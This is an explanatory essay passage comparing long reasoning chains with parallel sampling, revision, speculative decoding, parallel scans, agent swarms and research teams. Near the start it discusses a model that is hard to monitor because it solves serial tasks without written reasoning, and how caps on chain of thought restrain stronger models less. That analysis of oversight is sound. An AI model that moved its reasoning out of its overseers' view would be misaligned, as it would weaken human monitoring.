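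Two other tests showed a large jump. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a horizon of 30 minutes for mathematics alone, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The results of *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* are less likely to come from memorization, because software generated most of its 19 tasks. On these tasks, Astra's odds of solving a problem were about 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved a problem 20 percent of the time, Astra would solve it about 68 percent of the time. The gain was larger than expected from Astra's general ability.

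This does not necessarily mean that Astra is much deeper. A moderate increase in depth could explain large gains on some serial tasks, as it did for the small networks in the cup experiment. Or better training could have taught Astra more shortcuts that fit into the same number of layers.

An experiment with filler tokens suggests that depth isn't the only limit on Astra. Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points on competition mathematics and 3.7 points on hash functions. Filler adds no layers, so part of the difficulty must have been too little parallel computation within the forward pass. The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor guide to its serial depth, because a person may spend twenty minutes trying one approach after another, while a network can try several at once.

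Limiting an agent's written reasoning to 100 tokens caps the number of passes but not what the agent can accomplish in each. If models keep getting better at answering without written reasoning, the same limit will restrain them less, even if their passes get no deeper.

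## Whether long chains beat many short ones at equal compute

A fair test of serial depth against total computation gives one long chain and many short ones the same budget. Suppose a model may write 16,000 tokens on a problem. It can write one chain of thought, or write ten chains of 1,600 tokens and combine their answers with a vote or a verifier. If total computation is the limit, the two methods should do about equally well. If serial depth is the limit, the single chain should do better whenever the problem needs more steps than a short chain can fit.

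A test at equal tokens gives one long chain somewhat more computation than many short ones, because the model compares each new token with all earlier ones in its chain. In each layer, a chain of 16,000 tokens takes about 128 million comparisons, while ten chains of 1,600 take about 13 million in total. These comparisons are only part of the computation, so the overall difference is smaller than tenfold.

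If a chain of some length fails on a problem with probability f, two independent chains both fail with probability f². With a perfect verifier, doubling the length of one chain therefore beats sampling a second chain only if it brings the failure rate below f². If chains of 4,000 tokens fail 60 percent of the time, a chain of 8,000 tokens has to fail less than 36 percent of the time. The requirement is much lower when short chains almost never succeed. If they fail 99.9 percent of the time, the longer chain only has to succeed more than about 0.2 percent of the time.

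Benchmark averages can mislead here, as with repeated sampling, because the chance of solving a problem in one attempt differs between problems. If a model always solves the same half of a benchmark, giving it ten attempts at each problem solves no more problems than giving it one.

### A graph problem that defeats short chains

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, constructed problems on which long chains do vastly better than many short ones. The model sees a starting point, two destinations and a shuffled list of links between numbered points. The links connect the start to exactly one of the destinations, and the model has to say which, so guessing succeeds half the time.

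Their first theorem assumes that TC0 circuits cannot solve every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. Under that assumption, a transformer can solve the graph problem with one chain of polynomial length, but a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing on the hardest graphs. The vote does poorly because TC0 circuits can compute each short chain, and combining the answers adds only one more majority gate.

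For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model of reasoning in which an algorithm can learn about the graph only by asking for the neighbors of one point at a time. Suppose the graph is two separate paths of L points each. An algorithm can find the answer in L − 1 queries by following the path from the start. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, because it misses the link at the same position in both paths and can't tell which first part connects to which second part. For paths of 1,000 points, a chain of 499 queries therefore does no better than chance, and neither does a vote among a million such chains.

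The "bridge graph" counters the possible objection that these chains are too short to reach the destination. It has a row of intersections, with two routes from each one to the next, one twice as long as the other. An algorithm that explores outward from the start can't tell the two routes apart until it has followed one for some distance.

Suppose there are 100 intersections, each with routes of 10 and 20 links. The shortest way through has 1,000 links, and 3,000 queries are always enough, even with wrong turns. With 1,200 queries, the algorithm can finish only if it takes the longer route at no more than 20 intersections. It chooses each route at random with equal odds, so the chance of this is about 1 in 1.8 billion. Replacing one chain of 3,000 queries would therefore take around two billion chains of 1,200, and a verifier that recognizes a complete route. With a vote instead of a verifier,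 the number of chains is roughly squared, because almost all the votes are guesses and their errors have to cancel out.

The theorems prove this very large gap for chains that share nothing except their final answers, not for parallel computation in general. Graph connectivity has a fast parallel solution, as looped transformers show. If the short chains could share what they had found, each could explore part of the graph and they could combine their results. Mirtaheri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers are limited in the way their query model assumes.

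Their experiments fit the model. They trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with dead ends added. One transformer learned from examples of shortest routes, and another from depth-first searches, which follow one route until it ends and then go back to try another. On the largest graphs, the transformer trained on searches always found a valid route, and the one trained on shortest routes never did. The shortest-route transformer couldn't compute far enough ahead to identify the short route, so it in effect chose at random at each intersection, with a 1 in 768 chance of choosing correctly every time. At any fixed total number of tokens, lengthening the search-trained model's chains worked better than sampling more of them, even though a verifier checked every route.

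Similarly, three 32-billion-parameter language models needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance on small bridge graphs, and voting among up to 64 chains helped only when the chains were longer than that. However, the researchers produced the short chains by cutting off long ones and making the models answer. The models had used many of the first 1,000 tokens to describe their general approach, so a model trained to be brief might need far fewer.

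Training can also lead a model to write longer chains without anyone asking for them. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a transformer trained on direct routes and trained it further on its own successful attempts. On graphs with three stages, its success rate rose from 21 to 92 percent after four rounds of this training, and its chains grew longer as it learned to recover from wrong turns.

### Revising an answer or starting again

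On ordinary benchmarks, nobody controls how many dependent steps a problem needs. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues used competition mathematics problems to compare independent sampling with a model trained to revise its own answers. Revision worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. A mixture of the two worked best on hard problems, because revising an answer helps little when the initial approach is wrong.

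Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reported a much clearer advantage for revision. They gave five open models 3, 6 or 9 chains of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the parallel condition the chains were independent and the model voted. In the sequential condition each chain continued from the previous ones, with an instruction to look for errors, and the model then voted among the successive answers. The sequential method won in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six chains, the accuracies in percent on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) were:

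| Model | AIME, sequential | AIME, parallel | GPQA, sequential | GPQA, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7 | 30.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

The largest gaps probably come from the 4,096-token limit. A competition problem can take more tokens than that, and a parallel chain that reaches the limit has to answer without finishing, while a sequential one can continue in the next round. On the previous year's competition, Qwen3-235B scored 43.3 percent with three parallel chains and 40.0 percent with nine, so the extra votes did not help. If this explanation is right, the results support serial depth in the same way as the graph problem does. They show that a chain has to be long enough, but they don't show that lengthening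 it always helps.

Some of the figures also need caution. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2024 competition with six chains, the main results give the sequential method 66.7 percent, but the breakdown by voting rule gives it at most 56.7 percent, the same as the parallel method. In most of the tests the budget was a cap, so the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens. But on the science questions, Sharma and Chopra forced one model to use its whole budget, and the sequential method led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

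The difference was smaller in a test with much longer chains. The model in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) solved about 34 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt of about 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens per problem, it solved about 49 percent through repeated checking and revision and about 45 percent through parallel attempts.

By the calculation above, a budget of 160,000 tokens allows about 2.7 parallel attempts, which would solve 67 percent of the problems if all were equally hard and the model always recognized a correct program. The actual result was 22 percentage points lower because attempts often fail on the same problems and selection is imperfect or itself uses tokens.

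The gains from revision eventually leveled off. The best results in the programming study came from combining revision with parallel attempts, using 16 rounds of checking and revision in each of up to 16 parallel threads. This took up to 7.6 million tokens per problem.

### When longer thinking stops helping

Other experiments at equal tokens favor short chains. Several use budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes as a way to set a minimum length for a model's reasoning. When the model is about to stop, the program suppresses the end-of-reasoning marker and can add the word "Wait" so the model continues.

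*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain with many independent chains in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens on a school mathematics problem and was right 82.2 percent of the time. When it was prompted to continue, its accuracy rose to 87.3 percent at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000. Spending 16,000 tokens on independent chains and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to about 92 percent.

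They attribute both the rise and the fall to randomness. Longer thinking made the model's final answers more varied. They argue that a little more variety helps a model that is stuck on a wrong answer, but too much scatters its answers, so the early gain is an illusion. This explanation is hard to accept for the early gain, because the model was already right on more than four-fifths of the problems, where extra randomness could only hurt, and random changes rarely produce the right number on the rest.

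The ease of school problems explains part of the decline. A typical one takes only a few steps, so a model that could stop after 385 tokens has no dependent steps left to do, and every "Wait" gives it another chance to change a correct answer. In such cases the test measures the harm from continuing needlessly and provides little evidence about the value of depth. But accuracy also rose and then fell on AIME problems, which are far harder, so easy problems can't be the whole explanation. Small models may also be worse than large ones at detecting when they have finished.

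When a model answers the same question several times, the answers with shorter chains are more often correct. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), picking the answer with the shortest chain raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points compared with a random pick. Picking the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) uses this pattern in a method that needs little compute. The method starts N chains at once, takes the first one to finish and stops the rest. The result matches or beats a vote among complete chains.

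Neither finding shows that length itself lowers accuracy. A model that is failing to solve a problem tends to keep writing, so the failure may be what makes the chain long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on several AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy first rose with the length of its reasoning and then fell. One would expect this pattern if each problem needs a certain number of steps and something has gone wrong in most chains that run much longer.

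### Separate budgets for depth and total

A single token budget hides part of the trade. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, therefore measured two:

B_seq = tokens read and written on the path that leads to the final answer

B_total = tokens read and written in all calls, including discarded drafts

B_total stands for total compute and B_seq for waiting time, so they correspond roughly to work and serial depth. B_seq overstates depth by counting input tokens, which a model reads in parallel. It also leaves out discarded drafts, so it misses any time spent waiting for them.

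Madaan and colleagues compared a single long chain with two other methods. In sequential refinement, the model repeatedly improves one answer. In Parallel-Distill-Refine, it writes several drafts at once, condenses them into a short summary or picks out the best, and starts the next batch from the result. This is search in rounds, like batched evaluations in optimization. Unlike the chains in the graph theorems, drafts in one round can use what all the drafts in the previous round found.

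On AIME 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached nearly the same accuracy by both routes when B_total was 442,000 tokens:

| Method | B_total | B_seq | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential refinement, 17 rounds | 442,000 | 442,000 | 90.4 |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | 442,000 | 172,000 | 90.6 |

The parallel method needed less than 40 percent of the sequential tokens for the same result. At equal B_seq, it did better than refinement, which did better than one long chain. For OpenAI's o3-mini with a sequential budget of 49,000 tokens, the three methods scored 86.7, 81.5 and 76.9 percent respectively. At equal B_total, however, refinement was the most accurate across most budgets because it discards nothing.

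*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested models that skipped their usual reasoning, wrote many short solutions in parallel and kept the best. This method beat a single attempt with full reasoning and had much lower latency. But the comparison concerned time rather than total compute, and many parallel solutions can together use more tokens than one long chain.

Errors pass from round to round along with useful results. In one experiment, Madaan and colleagues carried forward only wrong drafts, and accuracy dropped sharply, more so for o3-mini than for Gemini. When they carried forward only correct drafts, accuracy rose. The results of a sequence of rounds are therefore limited by the model's ability to notice mistakes in earlier rounds. With independent chains, a mistake in one can't affect the others.

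### Tests on models of 2026

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and counted the cost of every call in dollars. Their baseline, a single answer of up to 131,072 tokens, was already a long chain. They tested ways to add computation to it. One method drew three answers and had the model choose among them. Another had the model criticize its answer and revise it if it found a fault. Both could use up to four times the baseline budget.

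Only two of the five low-cost models ran both methods. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer, 52 by choosing among three answers, and 48 by revising its answer. Both methods had the same budget limit, but choosing cost $0.176 per problem and revising only $0.096, because the model often approved its first answer and stopped. Qwen3-Next solved 31 problems with one answer and 30 with each method.

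Yang and colleagues give a formula for when revision helps. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) · r − p · d

which is positive only if p is below r/(r + d). A model that repairs 20 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of its correct ones gains from revision if its first answers are right less than 80 percent of the time. A stronger model with the same habits would lose. As models improve, then, revision has to spoil fewer correct answers just to stay useful. In the mathematics test it did very little either way. Flash gained two answers, one of them where it had previously returned nothing, and Qwen3-Next lost one.

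The results of parallel sampling depended on how the final answer was selected. Yang and colleagues had three candidate programs for each of 500 pairings of a model and a programming problem, and in 457 cases at least one program was correct. When the model judged its own candidates, it submitted a correct program in 376 cases and often failed to name a choice. Picking the program that passed the most example tests produced a correct one in 453 cases, with no further model calls. With the same candidates, a bad selector would have made parallel sampling look worse than a single answer, while a good one made it look better. Comparisons that use a weak vote or judge therefore understate what parallel computation can do.

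### Attempts that leave traces

For agents that act over hours, the budget is often time. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, compared agents with human experts at equal time budgets on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research-engineering tasks. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could split their time into many short attempts and keep the best, while each expert made one eight-hour attempt.

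The experts gained more from extra time because they could build on what they had learned, while an agent that started over repeated much of its earlier work. This fits the view that depth matters, but the experts and agents differed in far more than the length of their attempts, and METR matched the hours they spent rather than the number of operations they performed. The agents also ran on models from 2024, so the point at which people overtook them is out of date.

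More recent results suggest that giving agents more steps for reflection doesn't reliably help. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in a set of simulated apps when it worked normally, but only 55 when it stopped to review its progress after every two turns. Drafting several plans and carrying out one raised the total to about 82, a gain that could be due to chance. Several other models failed to produce usable plans in the required form, so their scores are weak evidence about planning.

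Best-of-N requires attempts that the agent can discard. In RE-Bench, an agent could start each attempt from a fresh copy of the task. In the simulated apps, an agent's actions had lasting effects, so Yang and colleagues could compare plans in parallel but not their outcomes. Outside a test, an agent that books the wrong flight on its first attempt will already have been charged for it when the second begins.

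## Whether more processors or more agents can replace time

An agent with a deadline can often accept wasted computation in exchange for a faster answer. For example, it might rent a thousand processors for an hour even if much of their work is redundant. How much time this saves depends on whether the extra processors can shorten the longest chain of dependent steps. Sometimes they can, even when the chain looks unavoidable.

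### Combining steps before taking them

A recurrence computes each state of a system from the previous one, so running it for T steps seems to require a chain of T operations. Mamba, the recurrent network that Redwood Research counts as shallow, uses recurrences of the form

s_t = a_t · s_{t−1} + b_t

The multiplier a_t and the added term b_t depend on the layer's input at position t but not on the state, so the hardware can compute all of them at once. Two updates in a row also amount to one update of the same form. Multiplying by a₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by a₂ and adding b₂, turns s into

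a₂a₁ · s + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

Processors can therefore combine neighboring updates before the state is computed. Suppose four updates replace s with 2s + 1, 3s − 2, 2s + 5 and −s + 4, in that order. One processor combines the first two into 6s + 1 while another combines the last two into −2s − 1. Combining these results gives −12s − 3. Starting from s = 1, this gives −15, the same result as applying the updates one at a time (3, 7, 19, −15).

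A parallel scan extends this method to all the intermediate states. In the first round, the processor at each position combines its update with the one before it. In later rounds, it combines its result with the result from two positions back, then four, then eight, and so on. After 20 rounds, each of a million positions has the combined effect of every update up to that position. This simple version performs about 20 million combinations, while a version with twice as many rounds needs only about two million.

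If every number in the state can influence every other, the multiplier becomes a matrix, and combining two updates takes far more computation than applying one. Mamba avoids this by giving each number in the state its own multiplier.

### Guessing the whole path

Nonlinear updates are harder to combine than linear ones. If each step turns s into s² + 1, the state after t steps is a polynomial of degree 2^t in the starting value. One multiplication can at most double the degree, so any arrangement of additions and multiplications needs at least t rounds to compute this polynomial. Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung proved results of this kind about fifty years ago, as Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*.

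Those results concern exact formulas. A computer that needs only the numerical states can instead guess all T of them and correct the guesses together. In each iteration it does the following:

1. It checks every step in parallel, measuring how far each guessed state is from what the update would produce from the guessed state before it.
2. It replaces each update with a linear approximation near the current guess.
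3. It solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan and takes the solution as the next guess.

The starting state is known, so after k iterations at least the first k states are correct, and the method needs at most T iterations. But each iteration contains a scan of about log₂ T rounds, so the method saves time only if it needs far fewer than T iterations.

Gonzalez and colleagues showed that the number of iterations depends on how predictable the system is, as measured by its largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. A small error in the state grows or shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(λt) after t steps. If λ is negative, small disturbances die out, and under suitable conditions the whole computation takes time proportional to (log T)². If λ is positive, the system is chaotic and convergence is usually too slow to be useful.

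Chaos causes trouble because a guess can pass almost every check and still be badly wrong. Suppose the first guessed state is off by a billionth and every later state follows correctly from it. The checks then show a single mismatch of a billionth, but with λ = 0.1 the guess is wrong by about 0.5 after 200 steps. The method measures its progress by these mismatches, so it has to remove a large error that barely affects that measure.

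Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on nine chaotic systems for 30,000 steps each. They also ran it on an "observer" of each system, a stable companion that reconstructs the full state from partial measurements. Here are four of the results:

| System | Exponent | Iterations | Observer's exponent | Observer's iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
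| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

Three iterations of a scan over 30,000 steps take about 45 rounds. Thirty thousand iterations would take about 450,000 rounds, 15 times as many as the sequential method. In separate timings of recurrent networks on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, the parallel method was about ten times faster than the sequential one for predictable networks and about ten times slower for unpredictable ones.

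An observer needs measurements from a system that has already run, so the observers' results do not mean that anyone can predict the Lorenz system in three iterations. The exponent doesn't fully explain the iteration counts, since the ABC system is more chaotic than Rössler's by this measure but took about a seventh as many iterations.

Nor does chaos prove that a long chain is necessary. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is a standard example of chaos, yet a formula gives its state after t steps directly:

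x_t = sin²(2^t · arcsin √x₀)

The argument about degrees doesn't apply to the formula, because the formula uses sines as well as addition and multiplication. But the formula needs about one more bit of precision for every step it skips.

Designers can also choose recurrences that are easy to run in parallel. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers limited the size of its weights, which kept its updates stable and let the parallel method converge quickly. They interpret a stable nonlinear recurrence as a stack of about log T linear ones. A recurrent network's serial depth can thus depend on its trained weights as well as its design. By contrast, a good scrambling function is highly unstable, since changing one bit of its input changes about half the bits of its output.

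### Guessing tokens ahead

Speculative decoding applies the same idea to text. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published it independently in 2022 and 2023. A small, fast model drafts the next k tokens. The large model then processes the whole draft in one forward pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own choice at each position. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement and replaces the next one with the large model's choice. If the models agree on all k tokens, the same pass supplies one more.

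Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others. The j-th drafted token survives only if it and all the earlier ones pass, which has probability α^j. Adding the token that the large model always supplies, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and a draft of four tokens, this is 3.36 tokens per pass. If drafting a token takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the large model, and checking five positions takes no longer than writing one token, a round takes as long as 1.2 passes, so the text is generated 2.8 times as fast. The large model processes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it keeps, so it does about 50 percent more work. The extra work adds little time because it uses processors that would otherwise be idle.

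In this example, lengthening the draft helps only up to eight tokens, where the speedup is about 3.1. Even if drafting took no time, the large model would still need on average one pass for every 1/(1 − α) = 5 tokens.

The method can leave the large model's output probabilities unchanged. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gives it q, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q. For example, suppose the large model would write "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent, while the small model writes "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" 10 percent. The program keeps seven-ninths of the drafted "yes" tokens, so 70 percent of all tokens are "yes". It replaces the other drafted "yes" tokens, 20 percent of the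 total, with "no", which brings the share of "no" from 10 to 30 percent.

Extra processors could check many drafts at once. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, covering every possible continuation takes 100,000 drafts for one token and 10 billion for two. The gain therefore comes mainly from text that a small, weaker model can predict, such as the end of a common phrase. If a token depends on a hard calculation that the small model can't do, the large model has to compute that token before the text after it can be generated.

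### Signals take time

Brent's bound leaves out the time processors need to exchange data. Light travels about 10 centimeters during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, and real signals are slower. A signal therefore needs at least a microsecond, or 3,000 ticks, to cross a data center 300 meters long.

Processors also take up space, so a machine with more of them is larger. If P processors form a compact block, the distance across it grows with the cube root of P. Suppose W independent operations share the machine and the results then have to cross it once. If a signal passes one processor per tick, the time in ticks is about

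T = W/P + P^(1/3)

A million processors take about a million ticks to do a trillion operations, and a billion processors take about 2,000. The fastest size is around 2.3 billion processors, which take about 1,750 ticks. A trillion processors would take about 10,000 ticks because the results take so long to travel.

David Fisher published general bounds of this kind in 1988. In t ticks, a result can depend only on processors within the distance a signal covers in that time. Their number is at most proportional to t³, and each has performed at most about t operations. The time for a result that depends on W operations therefore grows at least with the fourth root of W, or with the cube root if the processors are spread over a surface instead of filling a volume. This makes the polylogarithmic time in the definition of NC physically impossible for sufficiently large computations. For an agent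 whose steps take seconds, a microsecond of signal delay is negligible, and the time its helpers spend reading and writing messages matters much more.

### Agent swarms and critical steps

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to break a task into parts and hand them to subagents that work at the same time, according to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Only the main agent, which divides the task, learns during this training. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, because it would otherwise be hard to tell whether a failure came from dividing the task badly or from doing one part badly.

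Under ordinary training, the main agent tended to do everything itself, a failure the developers call "serial collapse". They added a reward for launching subagents, but that reward alone would encourage pointless ones, so they added another for subtasks the subagents complete. Both added rewards shrink to zero by the end of training, leaving only the reward for doing the task well.

To encourage speed, the developers limited "critical steps" instead of total steps. They divide a run into stages, in each of which the main agent acts and may launch a group of subagents:

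critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the main agent takes one step to launch three subagents, which take 10, 20 and 60 steps. The total is 91 steps, but only 61 are critical. If the main agent divided the same work evenly, with 30 steps each, the total would still be 91, but the critical steps would fall to 31. Critical steps measure serial depth, counted in agents' steps. Additional subagents don't increase the number of critical steps as long as none takes longer than the slowest existing one.

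Kimi announced that a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches. On WideSearch, a test that requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The swarm's advantage grew as the target score rose from 30 to 70 percent, because the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, from 1.8 to over 7 units, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. Kimi also claimed that the swarm cut running time by 80 percent in internal evaluations.

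All these figures come from the developer, and too little is public for others to reproduce the training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). WideSearch is also unusually well suited to parallel work. The swarm's accuracy there was 79.0 percent, against 72.7 percent for one agent. But a limit on critical steps lets a swarm do much more total work, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing the work, rather than doing more of it, improves accuracy.

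On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts, the swarm scored 78.4 percent and a single agent scored 60.6 percent. A single agent that cleared old material from its context scored 74.9 percent, so most of the swarm's advantage may come from having more context space, since each subagent has its own context and reports only what matters.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a speedup ratio, which is the number of steps all the agents would take one after another divided by the number of critical steps. The ratio can be misleading, because if ten subagents carry out the same search, it is nearly ten even though one subagent would have finished just as soon. The paper therefore considers the ratio alongside answer quality, critical steps and total tokens.

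### What teams gain and lose

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested whether Amdahl's law applies to teams of language models by timing teams of different sizes on tasks with different dependencies. Teams saved the most time on tasks with independent parts and almost none on highly serial tasks. Even on the most parallel tasks, their speedup was well below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

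Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked whether teams do better with the same computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. In the others, the agents followed a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. Each member of a team got fewer iterations than a single agent, to keep the maximum total equal. These are the single agent's average success rates and the relative changes for the best and worst kinds of team, all in percent:

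| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | +9.2 | −35 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +5.6 | −11 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7 | −19.2 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −2.1 | −14.9 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39.1 | −70.0 |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3 percent, but some gains and losses were very large. In the financial tasks, different agents could examine the news, company filings and business operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. The crafting tasks could not be usefully divided in this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third was necessary.

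The financial and crafting tasks scored almost the same on Kim and colleagues' measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so difficulty doesn't explain why teams helped with one and hurt with the other. Sequential dependence is a plausible explanation, but the crafting result also reflects a bad division of labor, since a coordinator could have left the whole task to one agent. Splitting the budget also gave each agent fewer consecutive iterations, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of coordination from the effect of reduced depth.

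The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams tend to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, but their statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. The AI models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

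Later work partly confirms the pattern. *PACE* (2026) compares these results with a study by Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and debating teams equal numbers of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, single agents led by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. With 100 tokens, debating teams led by almost 8 points, but that limit cut off both systems' reasoning.

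*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that combining cooperation with independence worked best. Ten separate teams of ten, with the best result kept, beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the study tried both. The ten teams also beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The advantage was greatest on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. On a task that required formalizing a mathematical proof, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 points out of 100, while the best team scored 54.8. When the single large team grew from 64 agents to 100, its score fell on all four tasks.

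How a team divides its work also matters. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) reports speedups of up to 2.1 times from dividing a programming project by the dependencies between its parts. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), teams that revised the division as they learned more completed 79.7 percent of tasks correctly, compared with 57.6 percent for teams with a fixed plan, and took about 40 percent less time. But teams without a leader did nearly as well, with 73.9 percent accuracy and similar times, and neither difference was statistically significant.

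There is no good evidence yet for an ideal number of agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on web-development tasks. They found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total tokens kept rising with team size. Tokens per agent fall automatically when more agents share a fixed cost, so the minimum doesn't show that eight agents finish sooner or write better software.

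### Is research serial or parallel?

These experiments involve tasks that take minutes or hours. There is a similar dispute over whether many researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a short deadline in research that takes years.

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues that serial time is a key resource in his field. In his simplified example, making an advanced AI system safe takes 1,000 person-years of research, with 900 in independent pieces that take five years each and 100 in four indivisible pieces that take 25 years each. Forty researchers could finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the others, and a million researchers could finish no sooner. If advanced AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the long pieces, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the other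 work.

Soares thinks the study of existing systems' behavior is relatively easy to divide, because many people can observe a system at once. He expects the theory to be much more serial, because new fields often grow up around subtly wrong concepts. He thinks it may take a new generation, trained in the old framework but not attached to it, to find better ones. He cites general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as work that probably required one person to think for years.

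The opposing argument is that researchers will be far more productive once there are advanced systems to study. More people will join, funding will grow, and a short period may contain more researcher-years than the decades before it. Soares replies that researcher-years cannot replace serial years if the theory has to go through several such conceptual changes.

His examples show that some discoveries came from long individual effort, but not that a larger group starting from different ideas would have needed as long. As with Brent's expressions, the serial chain may be specific to one way of doing the work. His model also doesn't establish what faster researchers could do. If an AI system can carry out the same reasoning ten times as fast, 25 years of thought would take two and a half years, but experiments that have to run for a fixed time would not speed up in the same way.

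In a thought experiment about AI research, a "slow corporation" has the same total computation for experiments as a leading AI developer, but fewer researchers and only a week instead of a year to use it. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress apparently agrees that labor and time matter even when computation stays fixed. If so, a company with very fast artificial researchers should make much more progress than today's developers. This second conclusion does not necessarily follow from the first, because today's developers may already have nearly as much labor as their computing power can use, in which case more would add little.

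Forecasters often discount parallel labor with an exponent. If N researchers work at a given speed, their effective labor is

speed × N^λ

where λ (here unrelated to the measure of chaos) lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4, ten times as many researchers are worth only 2.5 times as much, while researchers who think ten times as fast are worth ten times as much. Here is the effective labor of four groups with the same total amount of thinking:

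| Group | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers at normal speed | 16 | 251 |
| 100 researchers at 10 times the speed | 63 | 398 |
| 10 researchers at 100 times the speed | 251 | 631 |
| 1 researcher at 1,000 times the speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under this formula, adding researchers always helps, although by less and less, whereas in Soares's example nobody after the fortieth saves any time.

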